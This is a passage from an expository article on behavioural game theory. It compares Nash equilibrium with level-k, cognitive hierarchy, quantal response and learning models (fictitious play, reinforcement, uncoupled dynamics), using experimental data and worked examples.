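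In a third pair of games, which resembles the stag hunt, two people each choose an effort between 110 and 170 and receive the lower of the two efforts minus the cost of their own. A unit of effort costs 10 per cent of what it can earn in one game and 90 per cent in the other. In both games, any effort is an equilibrium if both people choose it, but people mostly chose high effort when the cost was low and low effort when the cost was high.

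Goeree and Holt selected these games to show equilibrium both succeeding and failing, so the even split between the two outcomes doesn't show how often equilibrium works. The successes also give less support to equilibrium reasoning than they seem to, because simpler ways of choosing lead to the same actions. In the symmetric version of matching pennies, people who chose without thinking would also split evenly between the two options. In the traveler's dilemma with R at 180, a person who had no idea what the other would claim should also claim 180, because the higher claimant loses so much.

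### Reasoning a few steps ahead

In a level-k model, each person reasons a limited number of steps beyond a simple starting behaviour. A level-0 player doesn't think about the others, and theorists usually assume that this player chooses at random. A level-1 player chooses a best response in the belief that everyone else is level-0, a level-2 player does so in the belief that everyone else is level-1, and so on.

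Random guesses in the guessing game average 50. If the fraction is p, a level-1 player therefore guesses 50p, a level-2 player 50p², and a level-k player 50pᵏ, ignoring the small effect of a player's own guess on the average. When p is two-thirds, the guesses are 33.3, 22.2, 14.8 and so on, approaching 0. In Nagel's sessions where p was one-half or two-thirds, almost half of first-round guesses were close to level 1 or level 2, and no more than a tenth were at level 3 or beyond.

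The cognitive hierarchy model, which Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong proposed in 2004, gives people more realistic beliefs. A level-2 player expects to meet both level-0 and level-1 players, in their true proportions, but assumes nobody else is at level 2 or higher. The share of people at level k follows a Poisson distribution, e^(−τ)τᵏ/k!, where τ is the average number of steps. Camerer and his colleagues recommended setting τ at 1.5, which puts 22 per cent of people at level 0, 33 per cent at level 1, 25 per cent at level 2, 13 per cent at level 3 and 7 per cent at higher levels.

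When p is two-thirds, a level-1 player again guesses 33.3. Among players below level 2, 40 per cent are at level 0 and 60 per cent at level 1, so a level-2 player expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and guesses two-thirds of that, 26.7. A level-3 player, who also takes level-2 players into account, guesses 23.9. The predicted average for the whole population is 33.5. The same calculation for Nagel's other fractions gives the following predictions.

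| Fraction | Equilibrium | Level 1 | Level 2 | Cognitive hierarchy average (τ = 1.5) | Observed average | Observed median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1/2** | 0 | 25 | 12.5 | 26.7 | 27.1 | 17 |
| **2/3** | 0 | 33.3 | 22.2 | 33.5 | 36.7 | 33 |
| **4/3** | 0 or 100 | 66.7 | 88.9 | 70.7 | 60.1 | 66 |

The cognitive hierarchy model's prediction is almost exactly right when the multiplier is 1/2, slightly too low when it is 2/3, and more than 10 too high when it is 4/3. These predictions are still far more accurate than those of equilibrium.

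These models also account for much of what Goeree and Holt found. A traveller who thinks the other's claim is random should claim about 290 when R is 5 and 180 when R is 180. In matching pennies with the payoff of 320, a level-1 Bruce expects an average of 180 from top and 60 from bottom, so he chooses top. A level-2 Sheila expects this and chooses right. With τ at 1.5, the cognitive hierarchy model predicts that 89 per cent of people in Bruce's position will choose top in this version and 11 per cent in the version with 44. Goeree and Holt observed 96 and 8 per cent.

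Reasoning at a higher level does not always bring people closer to equilibrium, and in some games it can take them further away. *Level-k Thinking in the Extensive Form* (2023) describes a small game in which the row player chooses up at level 1, down at levels 2 and 3, and up again at levels 4 and 5. The column player also switches back and forth, and the cycle continues at every higher level.

### Do theorists choose the levels to fit?

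If theorists can choose both the starting behaviour and the number of people at each level, their model may be able to fit almost anything. In the cycling game, some mix of levels 1 to 4 can produce any split between up and down. Theorists also describe level-0 players differently in different games. Nagel has them guess 50. In the 11–20 game of Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein, people ask for an amount between 11 and 20 shekels and receive it, plus a bonus of 20 if they asked for exactly one less than their opponent. Level-0 players in this game ask for 20, the highest amount, rather than choosing at random.

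Nagel's design answers part of this objection. If people started from 100 instead of 50, people at every level would guess 100 when the fraction is four-thirds, but most didn't. Nagel used 50 as the starting point for all three fractions, and in each case first-round guesses clustered near the predicted steps significantly more than between them.

Researchers have also looked for games in which the simplest version fails. This version puts everyone at level 1, so it has no mix of levels to adjust. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) describes 23,137 first-time choices in 486 games with three actions per player, including 200 games that an algorithm designed so that level 1 would predict badly. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) reports that level 1 with some random error still predicts the distribution of choices well across the 466 distinct games, and suggests that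 initial play is often "rather unstrategic".

The mix of levels is harder to defend. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, used ten earlier experiments to estimate τ at between 0.51 and 0.59, about a third of the recommended 1.5. But a τ of 0.55 predicts an average of about 39 in Nagel's sessions with a fraction of a half, where the actual average was 27, so no single value seems to fit both sets of results. Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, ran a version of the 11–20 game with the numbers 1 to 10. A fixed mix of levels should produce the same pattern in both games, but the most common choice moved from the fourth-highest number to the third-highest, and choices were more spread out. The people were different too, so this isn't a clean test, but it suggests that we can't measure the mix of levels in one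 game and assume it holds in another.

Another way to test the model is to ask people what they expect. Gill and Rosokha (2026) did this in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, with 394 Purdue University students who played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The students played 25 series of rounds, and each series had a 75 per cent chance of continuing after every round. Before each series, students chose one of ten plans, such as always defecting, or cooperating until the other player defects. In the first and last series, they also stated how likely they thought others were to choose each plan.

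These beliefs matter because choices alone reveal little about a student's level. A student who always defects may be level 1, because she thinks others pick their plans at random, or level 2, because she expects others to always defect. Gill and Rosokha assigned a student to one of these levels only if both her plan and her stated beliefs fitted it within a margin of error. A substantial fraction of students met this standard. The researchers had to choose the margin themselves, and they used the one that sorted the most students into exactly one of the two levels, though they report similar results with other margins. Students who scored higher on a reasoning test were more likely to be level 2 than level 1.

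The experiment looks at how newcomers approach a whole series of rounds, whereas earlier studies applied level-k reasoning one round at a time. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, everyone above level 0 defects. Over the whole series, always defecting is an equilibrium, but so is cooperating until the other person defects, so newcomers face the same coordination problem as the team in the stag hunt.

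### Testing the models on new games

A model with more parameters can fit old data better without predicting new behaviour any better. Wright and Leyton-Brown, who had 13,863 choices from 142 games, therefore tuned each model on nine-tenths of the games and scored it by the probability it gave to people's choices in the rest.

In 82 per cent of the games, at least one person chose an action that had zero probability in every Nash equilibrium. Under Nash equilibrium alone, the data would be impossible, so Wright and Leyton-Brown assumed that people sometimes choose at random and otherwise play the equilibrium. Where a game had several equilibria, they reported the best, worst and average scores.

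Even with this allowance, equilibrium predicted worse than all five behavioural models in eight of the ten datasets. One exception was an experiment on fourth- and fifth-year finance and accounting students, and Wright and Leyton-Brown suggest that this unusual group may explain the result. Equilibrium could also do well on Goeree and Holt's games, but only if the researchers picked the best-fitting equilibrium after seeing the data. Its average score across all the equilibria was poor, even on the half of those games that Goeree and Holt had chosen to suit it.

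Level-k and the cognitive hierarchy scored about the same. In half of the comparisons, they scored worse than models in which people reason without a fixed limit but sometimes make mistakes, less often when a mistake would reduce their payoff more. The model with the best overall score, which Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson proposed in 1994, combines a limited number of reasoning steps with mistakes of this kind. Newcomers seem to stop reasoning early and also make mistakes when choosing.

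In a more varied test, Nash equilibrium predicted people's choices slightly better than the cognitive hierarchy did. Manning and Horton defined 883,320 games in which two people each pick a number and can earn a bonus, for instance if their numbers differ by exactly 6. They drew 1,500 of the games at random and recruited about three people to play each one. Their main aim was to test AI agents, built from a language model with instructions to reason to various depths. The agents gave people's actual choices 1.38 times the probability that Nash equilibrium with 20 per cent random play gave them, and 1.48 times the probability that the cognitive hierarchy with τ at 1.5 gave them.

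But the agents gave those choices only 1.22 times the probability they would have if every number were equally likely. A forecaster who gave every number the same probability would therefore have predicted the choices better than both theories. The test was hard because nobody could tune the theories to these games, and a theory that puts a lot of probability on one number out of as many as twenty scores badly when that number is wrong. But anyone predicting how people will behave in a situation that nobody has studied cannot tune a theory to it either. Manning and Horton added the comparison with the cognitive hierarchy after the experiment.

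### How much of first-time play is predictable?

People differ, so no model can predict every choice. To judge a model, we need to know how well the best possible model would do. *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) estimated that limit with a neural network, a flexible program that learns patterns from data without a theory of how people reason. The researchers trained it on 93,460 choices by 4,673 people in 2,416 games with two actions per player. Each person played 20 games against different partners, with no feedback and small stakes. The researchers scored each model from 0 per cent, for random guessing, to 100 per cent, for predicting as well as the network.

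| Model | Share of achievable prediction |
|---|---|
| **Nash equilibrium** | 22% |
| **Level 1, with error and a preference for safer payoffs** | 82% |
| **Level 2, with the same and separate beliefs about others' errors** | 86% |
| **Level 1, with the amount of error varying by game** | 91% |
| **Level 2, with own error and beliefs about others' errors varying by game** | 96% |
| **The same, with the mix of levels also varying by game** | 97% |

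Unlike in the comparisons above, the score for Nash equilibrium makes no allowance for error, but it also leaves out a measure on which Nash equilibrium does even worse. In a preprint of the study, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) report that the equilibrium's average squared error was nearly twice that of random guessing, because it often predicts that everyone will choose the same action when people choose different ones. The researchers also excluded games like matching pennies, whose only equilibrium is in mixed strategies.

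Most of the later improvement comes from letting the amount of error depend on the game. Letting the mix of levels vary as well adds only one percentage point. So how reliably people find a good response changes more from game to game than how many steps they reason. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to complexity, meaning how hard it is to predict the other player and choose a response.

One source of complexity is having to weigh payoffs against each other. Suppose Bruce's top row pays 17 if Sheila chooses left and 30 if she chooses right, while his bottom row pays 34 or 15. If he thinks she is equally likely to choose either, bottom is better by one point on average, but to see this he has to weigh a gain of 17 in the left column against a loss of 15 in the right. If bottom paid 18 or 31 instead, it would be one point better whichever she chose, and he could see this at a glance.

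Games are also harder when the equilibrium takes more steps to find, and when payoffs are large, varied or unequal between the players. They are easier when some equilibrium gives both players their highest possible payoff. The researchers combined these features into an index and tested it on 500 new games with about 1,000 new people. In games the index rated as more complex, people's choices depended less on which action paid more. People also took longer over these games and were less sure of their answers, though both correlations were modest (0.23 and 0.24). In the preprint, the index accounted for about a third of the variation between games in how much people erred.

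The preprint also compares models with limited reasoning to quantal response equilibrium, in which people choose better actions more often but not always, and hold correct beliefs about how often others choose each action. Quantal response equilibrium scored 86 per cent when it included a preference for safer payoffs and separate beliefs about others' errors, the same as the level-2 model with those additions. These data don't settle whether newcomers stop reasoning early or play something like an equilibrium with mistakes, but they count strongly against models in which newcomers make no mistakes.

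## People who make mistakes: equilibrium without perfect choice

Game theorists first modelled mistakes as a way of choosing between equilibria. In 1975 Reinhard Selten imagined players whose hands might "tremble", making them occasionally take an action they did not intend. An equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect if each player's strategy is still a best response when the others tremble in this way, as the trembles become ever rarer. This describes players who almost never err, and even practised people may not play such an equilibrium. Neugebauer, Sadrieh and Selten (2025) tested for trembling-hand perfection in experiments with a game called Selten's horse and, to their surprise, found very little support for it.

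Newcomers often make mistakes, especially when the actions are hard to tell apart. Psychologists had found the same pattern when they asked people which of two lights was brighter. In *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) applied the idea to payoffs, so that players make more mistakes when the payoffs of their actions are closer together.

### Choosing better actions more often

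Quantal response equilibrium combines mistakes of this kind with correct beliefs about what others do. The usual version, called logit, gives action a the probability

P(a) = e^(λπ(a)) / Σ e^(λπ(b)),

where π(a) is the average payoff of a, given how often the others choose each of their actions, and the sum covers every action b that the player could take. The number λ is called precision. When λ is 0, people choose at random, and as λ grows they come closer to always choosing the best action. With only two actions, the probability of the first is 1/(1 + e^(−λx)), where x is how much more it pays on average.

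The average payoffs depend on everyone's probabilities, which in turn depend on the average payoffs. In equilibrium, the probabilities produce the same average payoffs they are based on. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that such an equilibrium always exists and that it approaches a Nash equilibrium as the errors vanish.

We can work this out for Goeree and Holt's version of matching pennies in which top and left pays Bruce 320 cents and every other payoff is 40 or 80, as before. If Bruce chooses top with probability p and Sheila chooses left with probability q, top pays him 320q − 40 more than bottom on average, and left pays her 40 − 80p more than right. The equilibrium conditions are therefore

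p = 1/(1 + e^(−λ(320q − 40))) and q = 1/(1 + e^(−λ(40 − 80p))).

These equations have no neat solution, but a spreadsheet can solve them by trial and error. Take λ = 0.03. If Sheila chooses left 30.3 per cent of the time, top pays Bruce 57 cents more than bottom, so by the formula he chooses top 84.7 per cent of the time. Right then pays Sheila 27.8 cents more than left, so by the formula she chooses left 30.3 per cent of the time, the same percentage we started with.

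| Precision (λ, per cent of money) | Bruce chooses top | Sheila chooses left |
|---|---|---|
| **0 (random choice)** | 50% | 50% |
| **0.01** | 74% | 45% |
| **0.03** | 85% | 30% |
| **0.1** | 71% | 15% |
| **1** | 52% | 12.5% |
| **Nash equilibrium** | 50% | 12.5% |
| **Observed by Goeree and Holt** | 96% | 16% |

Mistakes here shift choices systematically away from the Nash equilibrium, as well as scattering them around it. When Sheila makes many mistakes, she chooses left often enough that top pays Bruce well, and a moderately careful Bruce takes advantage by choosing top. As Sheila becomes more careful, she avoids left and Bruce's advantage disappears. The model therefore explains why Bruce's own payoff affects his choice, which Nash equilibrium does not.

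But no single value of λ predicts that Bruce will choose top more than about 85 per cent of the time, and the observed figure was 96. Given what the others did, people in Bruce's position had 11 cents at stake, and 96 per cent of them chose the better action. People in Sheila's position had 37 cents at stake, but only 84 per cent did. No formula can fit this if it assumes that both groups were equally careful and that costlier errors are rarer. Sheila's group probably did worse because they were playing for the first time and some of them had not realised how popular top would be. Anyone who expected an even split would have expected to earn the same from left and right.

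### What a newcomer would have to know

Quantal response equilibrium drops Mailath's first heroic assumption, maximization, but keeps the second, that expectations are correct. Sheila has to know how often Bruce errs. That depends on how often he expects her to err, so she has to be right about that too. After a hundred rounds she could count his errors, but before the first round she has no record of his play, and predicting a stranger's mistakes may be no easier than predicting a stranger's best response.

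Whether she gets this right can matter a great deal. In a two-person stag hunt with the payoffs used earlier, high effort pays 5p − 3 more than low effort, where p is the chance that the other person works hard. Suppose λ is 1.3. If Bruce were certain that Sheila would work hard, he would do so 93 per cent of the time. Knowing this, Sheila would gain slightly less from working hard and would do so 90 per cent of the time, which would lower Bruce's figure to 87 per cent. The decline continues until each works hard only about 2 per cent of the time, which is the only equilibrium. If λ is 1.5, there is also an equilibrium in which each works hard 91 per cent of the time.

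When they are certain of each other, people with these two values of λ make mistakes 7 and 5 per cent of the time, respectively. A newcomer could hardly notice the difference, yet sustained hard work is an equilibrium only for the pair who make fewer mistakes. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, point out more generally that the high-effort equilibrium can disappear with enough noise.

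### Can the model fit any behaviour?

One way to derive the formula is to suppose that people see each action's average payoff with a random error added, and choose whichever looks best. The error might be a miscalculation, or something people care about that the theorist left out. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) proves that the theory predicts nothing if we don't know how these errors are distributed. In any game with finitely many players and actions, any behaviour that gives every action some chance is a quantal response equilibrium for some distribution of errors. This remains true if the errors must average zero and either be independent across actions or have the same distribution for every action.

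Suppose one action is worth 1 and another is worth 2, and people judge the second correctly. Nine times in ten they overrate the first by 2, and one time in ten they underrate it by 18. Their errors average zero, but they choose the worse action 90 per cent of the time.

Haile and colleagues argue that a close fit to behaviour in one game is weak evidence for the concept unless the researcher limited the possible errors beforehand, but they do not conclude that the concept is wrong.

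Goeree and colleagues reply that researchers almost always assume that the errors are independent and have the same distribution for every action, which excludes the trick above. People must then choose the better of two actions more than half the time. In the matching pennies game, Bruce must therefore choose top more than half the time and Sheila must choose left between 12.5 and 50 per cent of the time, which excludes over four-fifths of the possible combinations. In a "regular" quantal response equilibrium, theorists place such limits directly on behaviour. Every action has some chance of being chosen, choice probabilities change smoothly with payoffs, an action becomes more likely when its average payoff rises, and better actions are more likely than worse ones.

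How much these limits exclude depends on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma they allow any rate of cooperation below a half, which Goeree and colleagues call "some empirical content, but not much". A better test is to keep the error parameter λ the same and change the game. The economist Russell Cooper and his colleagues ran experiments with two games. In a prisoner's dilemma, people cooperated 20 to 25 per cent of the time in later rounds. The model with λ at 0.4 predicts 22 per cent, and Nash equilibrium predicts 0. In a coordination game where each person wanted the other to give way, people gave way 37 per cent of the time. The model with the same λ predicts 39 per cent, and Nash equilibrium predicts 25.

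The volunteer's dilemma provides a test that does not depend on finding the right λ. Everyone in a group benefits if at least one person volunteers, but volunteering is costly. If the benefit is four times the cost, the chance that nobody volunteers in the symmetric Nash equilibrium rises from 12.5 per cent in a group of three to 22 per cent in a group of twelve, because each person relies more on the others. In an experiment by Goeree, Holt and Angela Smith, having no volunteers instead became steadily rarer as groups grew. Quantal response equilibrium predicts that this will become rare in large groups for any value of λ, since some people volunteer even when it doesn't pay.

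Other comparisons across games have gone less well. Haile and colleagues found that researchers typically estimated a new λ for each version of a game, which makes the test much weaker. They cite one study in which a single λ explained how behaviour changed in the traveler's dilemma, but others in which a fixed λ failed. Wright and Leyton-Brown's test is more encouraging, because quantal response equilibrium was among the models that usually beat Nash equilibrium.

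In *A theoretical framework to explain non-Nash equilibrium strategic behavior in experimental games*, Madadi Asl and Sadeghi (2025) give each model player a "temperature", which is higher the more randomly the player chooses. They used data from Dutch students who divided 100 points, worth one euro, in either the ultimatum game, where the other person could refuse the division, or the dictator game, where the other person could not. They estimated the temperature from offers in one game, used it to predict offers in the other, and report good agreement both ways. However, a dictator doesn't have to predict anyone's response. If we treat the points a dictator keeps as the payoff, someone who likes to share will seem irrational, which is the mistake Weibull warned about.

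Assuming independent errors creates a different problem, because the predictions then depend on how a theorist lists the actions. Suppose Bruce can drive home by either of two equally good roads. The logit formula predicts that he takes each half the time. If a theorist lists the two identical lanes of one road as separate actions, the formula predicts that Bruce takes that road two-thirds of the time. Errors about the two lanes should be related, but allowing them to be related in any way whatsoever brings back the problem that Haile and colleagues found.

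Gui and Taşkesen (2025), in *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs*, propose a compromise. People see only the payoff of the action they take, so they can learn how uncertain each action is but not how the uncertainties are related. In the model, they optimistically assume the relation that makes their best option look as good as possible on average. The theory makes testable predictions if we fix the distribution of errors for each action separately; otherwise, it can again fit anything. So far Gui and Taşkesen have illustrated it with simulations, so we don't yet know whether people are optimistic in this way.

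### Letting beliefs be wrong as well

Jacob Goeree and Philippos Louis relax both of Mailath's assumptions in *M Equilibrium* (2018). Their theory has no precision parameter. It requires only that people choose actions more often the better they believe those actions to be, and that their beliefs rank the actions in the same order as correct beliefs would. In the matching pennies game, Sheila needs to believe only that Bruce chooses top more than half the time. Goeree and Holt's result is an M equilibrium even if she expects 60 per cent when the true figure is 96.

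But so is every other result in which Bruce chooses top more than half the time and Sheila chooses left between 12.5 and 50 per cent of the time. *S Equilibrium* (2023) argues that such sets can be unrealistically large even in simple games. The theory is easier for newcomers to satisfy partly because it predicts less. It still requires people to know which action is better, which is hard when the two are nearly equal.

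Cursed equilibrium, which Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin proposed in 2005, relaxes the assumption of correct beliefs in a different way. It applies when people have private information. In this model, people correctly predict how often others take each action, but underestimate how much those actions depend on what the others know.

Suppose Sheila's used car is equally likely to be worth $2,000 or $6,000 to her. She knows which, but Bruce does not. In either case, the car is worth $1,000 more to him than to her. The price is $4,500, so she sells only if the car is worth $2,000 to her, which makes it worth $3,000 to him. If Bruce understands this, he refuses to buy. If he completely ignores what her willingness to sell implies about the car, he values it at $5,000, the average of $3,000 and $7,000, so he pays $4,500 and loses $1,500.

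Eyster and Rabin measure the error with a number χ between 0 and 1. Bruce values the car at $3,000 + $2,000χ, so he buys if χ is above 0.75. Given his beliefs, he chooses correctly, and he may know exactly how often Sheila sells. Many newcomers probably make this mistake, since knowing how often people do something is much easier than knowing why.

### Mistakes among practised players

If mistakes came only from inexperience, Nash equilibrium should predict well after enough practice. In *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2×2-Games*, Selten and Chmura (2008) had 864 students in Bonn each play one of twelve games resembling matching pennies. Students played 200 rounds against randomly changing opponents and learned the opponent's choice and payoff after each round. Selten and Chmura compared Nash equilibrium with quantal response equilibrium and three theories in which players rely on limited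 experience instead of perfect beliefs.

In action-sampling equilibrium, people choose the best response to the few past choices of their opponents that they remember. In payoff-sampling equilibrium, they compare the payoffs from a few trials of each of their own actions. In impulse balance equilibrium, people are drawn towards whichever action would have paid more in the last round, with losses counting double. They choose each action just often enough that the pulls in both directions balance.

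The table covers the six games in which the players' payoffs always add up to the same total. Each cell shows how often row players choose up, then how often column players choose left, in per cent. The quantal response predictions use a λ of 1 per point.

| Game | Nash | Quantal response (λ = 1) | Impulse balance | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 9, 91 | 4, 63 | 7, 58 | 8, 69 |
| **2** | 18, 73 | 16, 57 | 17, 49 | 22, 53 |
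| **3** | 27, 91 | 17, 76 | 16, 77 | 20, 79 |
| **4** | 36, 82 | 27, 73 | 26, 71 | 29, 74 |
| **5** | 36, 73 | 31, 65 | 30, 63 | 33, 66 |
| **6** | 45, 64 | 42, 61 | 40, 60 | 45, 60 |

If we plot each pair of percentages as a point, the Nash prediction is typically about 16 percentage points from the observed one across all twelve games. The distance is about 6 points for impulse balance and 7 for quantal response equilibrium with λ at 1. Nash equilibrium did well in game 6, where every theory predicts a fairly even split.

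Selten and Chmura originally reported that quantal response equilibrium fitted only slightly better than Nash equilibrium. They had set λ at 8.84, which implies that people make so few mistakes that the two theories' predictions nearly coincide. Brunner, Camerer and Goeree (2011), in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2 X 2 Games*, corrected errors in the calculations and found that Nash equilibrium clearly fitted worst, while the other four theories did about equally well. They also found that in other experiments impulse balance did well because it counts losses double. When the other three theories also allowed for people's dislike of losses, they did better than impulse balance.

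Selten, Chmura and Goerg (2011) accepted the corrections in their reply. All four alternatives still beat Nash equilibrium by a statistically significant margin, and on their tests the two sampling theories were also somewhat better than quantal response equilibrium. They disputed the point about losses, because counting losses double made the sampling theories perform worse in their own twelve games. They also noted that Brunner and colleagues' estimates of λ ranged from 0 to 3.62 across sets of very simple games, and asked what researchers can learn about behaviour from a number they must adjust each time. The best-fitting sample sizes varied too, so the sampling theories have a similar problem.

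Nash equilibrium's predictions were slightly more accurate in the second hundred rounds, when players had more practice, than in the first, but they were still the least accurate of the five.

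## When repeated experience leads to equilibrium in theory

The best defence of Nash equilibrium for ordinary people is that they can reach it by trial and error. They adjust what they do according to how it goes, and an equilibrium is where they stop adjusting. Fudenberg and Levine (2016), in *Whither Game Theory*, give the example of rush-hour traffic. If the side streets are faster than the main road, some drivers will discover this and switch, until the side streets are no longer faster. They do this without thinking through the rational choices of everyone else on the road. Mailath also regards learning as the least problematic justification for Nash equilibrium.

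Whether this defence works depends on how people adjust, and theorists have studied several possible procedures.

### Counting, reinforcement and attraction

In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each player tracks how often the other has taken each action. The player treats these frequencies as the probabilities of the other's next action and chooses a best response. The first choice is arbitrary.

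Suppose Bruce and Sheila play a two-person stag hunt, where a player should choose high effort only if the other does so more than 60 per cent of the time. Bruce starts with high effort and Sheila with low.

| Round | Sheila's hard work so far | Bruce chooses | Bruce's hard work so far | Sheila chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | – | high | – | low |
| **2** | 0 of 1 | low | 1 of 1 | high |
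| **3** | 1 of 2 | low | 1 of 2 | low |
| **4** | 1 of 3 | low | 1 of 3 | low |

They slack from the third round on, which is an equilibrium, though not the one they would prefer. If they had responded only to the previous round, they would have swapped places forever.

Fictitious play can also lead people to an equilibrium that they cannot reach by reasoning. In Bernheim's game, Bruce and Sheila cycle if they start at a and w and each responds to the other's last choice. If each responds to all of the other's past choices, as in fictitious play, they settle on the equilibrium, b and x, by the tenth round.

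Fictitious play involves no randomness, so a clever opponent can predict and exploit it. A tiny change in the record of past play can also completely change a player's choice. In 1993 Drew Fudenberg and David Kreps therefore added small random shocks to the payoffs. If play settles in this "smooth" version, it settles on a quantal response equilibrium, not a Nash equilibrium.

Players who use fictitious play must know their own payoffs and watch what others do. Reinforcement learning, which Alvin Roth and Ido Erev brought into game theory from psychology, requires neither. In a simple version, each action has a propensity, and the player chooses actions with probabilities proportional to their propensities. Whenever the player takes an action, the payoff is added to that action's propensity. Suppose Bruce starts with a propensity of 3 for working hard and 3 for slacking. If he works hard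 while Sheila slacks, he gets 0 and his propensities stay the same. If he then slacks and gets 3, his propensity to slack rises to 6, so he will slack in the next round with probability two-thirds.

Experience-weighted attraction, which Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho proposed in 1999, combines these ideas. The action a player took gets credit for its full payoff, and every other action gets credit for a fraction of the payoff it would have given. A later version by Ho, Camerer and Juin-Kuan Chong gives full credit to actions the player didn't take if they would have done at least as well, and none to the others. So when Bruce works hard alone, he learns from the 3 he missed. In this version, how far back players look depends on how many actions the Nash equilibrium uses. Fudenberg and Levine question this detail, since players would have to know the equilibrium in order to learn it.

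### If play settles

When fictitious play settles on one action for each player, those actions form a Nash equilibrium. Suppose that from some round on Bruce always chooses b and Sheila always chooses x. Sheila's earlier choices make up a shrinking part of Bruce's record, so he becomes increasingly confident that she will choose x. If another action were a better response to x, Bruce would eventually switch to it. He never does, so b must be a best response to x. By the same argument, x must be a best response to b.

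A similar argument covers mixed equilibria. If the proportions in both records settle, any action that Bruce keeps using regularly must be a best response to Sheila's long-run proportions, and the same holds for Sheila's actions against his.

Even when the proportions of players' choices settle at an equilibrium, the outcomes can differ from those the equilibrium predicts. Suppose Bruce and Sheila meet every day in a corridor, and they can pass only if both keep left or both keep right. At the start Bruce has a slight hunch that Sheila will keep right, and she has a slight hunch that he will keep left, each worth half an observation. He keeps right, she keeps left, and they block each other. What each has just seen outweighs the hunch, so both switch sides and block each other again, and this continues every day. Each keeps left half the time, as in the mixed equilibrium, but they never pass,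 whereas in that equilibrium they would pass every other day on average. Real people would notice the pattern, which fictitious players don't look for.

Mailath adds that a population that imitates success may not reach equilibrium unless someone tries the better strategy. If none of a group of cautious traders has ever thought of bargaining boldly, the group can remain cautious even though a bold trader would do better.

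### Play that never settles

In 1964 Lloyd Shapley showed that fictitious play can cycle forever. His example resembles rock, paper, scissors, except that both players get something whenever they don't tie.

| | Sheila: left | Sheila: centre | Sheila: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bruce: top** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **Bruce: middle** | 1, 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **Bruce: bottom** | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

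In the only equilibrium, both players choose each of their three actions with equal probability and get an average payoff of 1. Suppose they start at top and centre. Sheila would do better with right, so she switches. Eventually Bruce does better by switching to middle, and then Sheila moves to left. They continue this way through the six cells that don't pay zero. If players switch only when another action is strictly better, they stay in the first five cells for 1, 3, 9, 24 and 63 rounds. Each stay lasts longer than all the earlier ones combined, so the proportions in which they play their actions never settle.

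Like fictitious play, many other learning rules can fail to reach Nash equilibrium. In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) call a rule uncoupled if a player's adjustments can depend on the player's own payoffs and on what everyone is doing, but not on the other players' payoffs. Fictitious play and reinforcement learning are both uncoupled. Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no smooth, deterministic uncoupled rule based only on players' current probabilities of choosing each action can guarantee stable convergence to Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games with only one equilibrium.

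In a game that James Jordan introduced, Bruce, Sheila and Matt each show heads or tails. Bruce wants to differ from Sheila, Sheila from Matt, and Matt from Bruce. Each gets 1 for succeeding, and in equilibrium everyone shows heads half the time. If Bruce instead gets 1.1 when he succeeds by showing heads, he is indifferent between heads and tails only if Sheila shows heads 52.4 per cent of the time. Her equilibrium probability therefore depends on his payoff, which her rule cannot use.

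Suppose Sheila shows heads 52.4 per cent of the time and the others show it half the time. If Bruce's payoff is 1.1, they are in equilibrium, so she must not change her probability. If his payoff were 1, she would be away from equilibrium, but her own payoffs and everyone's behaviour would be the same, so under her rule she would still not change it. The same is true of every small departure and every player, so nobody corrects their own departures while the others are at their equilibrium probabilities. A stable equilibrium requires some such correction. The matrix describing the players' adjustments has zeros on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues add up to zero, whereas stability requires them all to have negative real parts.

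The proof does not assume anything about whether the players are rational. Aumann and Brandenburger found that rational players who know their own payoffs and everyone's choices are in equilibrium, but the proof shows that an uncoupled learner can have the same information and still fail to reach equilibrium.

### Ways around the obstacle

Players can do better if they remember more. Toonsi and Shamma (2025), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, let uncoupled learners also keep track of internal quantities such as forecasts. For any isolated equilibrium in which players use all their actions, some rule of this kind leads players to it from nearby starting points. But Toonsi and Shamma also construct pairs of games in which no single rule can learn such an equilibrium in both. People would therefore need to know something about the game before choosing a learning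 rule.

Hart and Mas-Colell's *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* shows that players who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can also reach an equilibrium in which nobody randomizes, whenever the game has one. In one such rule, players repeat their action if nobody changed actions between those rounds and their own action was a best response to the others'. Otherwise they choose at random. Once the group has played an equilibrium twice in a row, nobody changes actions again. But the search is blind, so when ten players with two actions each are all choosing at random, their chance of playing a particular equilibrium in both of the next two rounds is about one in a million.

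Players could also use each other's payoffs. *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) proves that even this does not always help. The proof covers every continuous rule that involves no chance and keeps players at an equilibrium once they reach it. Convergence here requires a score that falls whenever the players are out of equilibrium and is the same across any connected set of equilibria. In one game with three actions per player, no such rule converges in this sense.

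The equilibria of that game form a closed loop, while the set of all possible mixed strategies is solid, with no hole. A rule that drew every starting point into the loop would have to shrink the solid set onto a thin ring around the loop without tearing it, which is as impossible as shrinking a drumskin onto its rim without tearing it. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work, extended the result to approximate equilibria in variants of the game. In those variants, convergence fails even if players may settle wherever nobody can gain more than about 0.09 by switching strategy, when payoffs range from 0 to 1.

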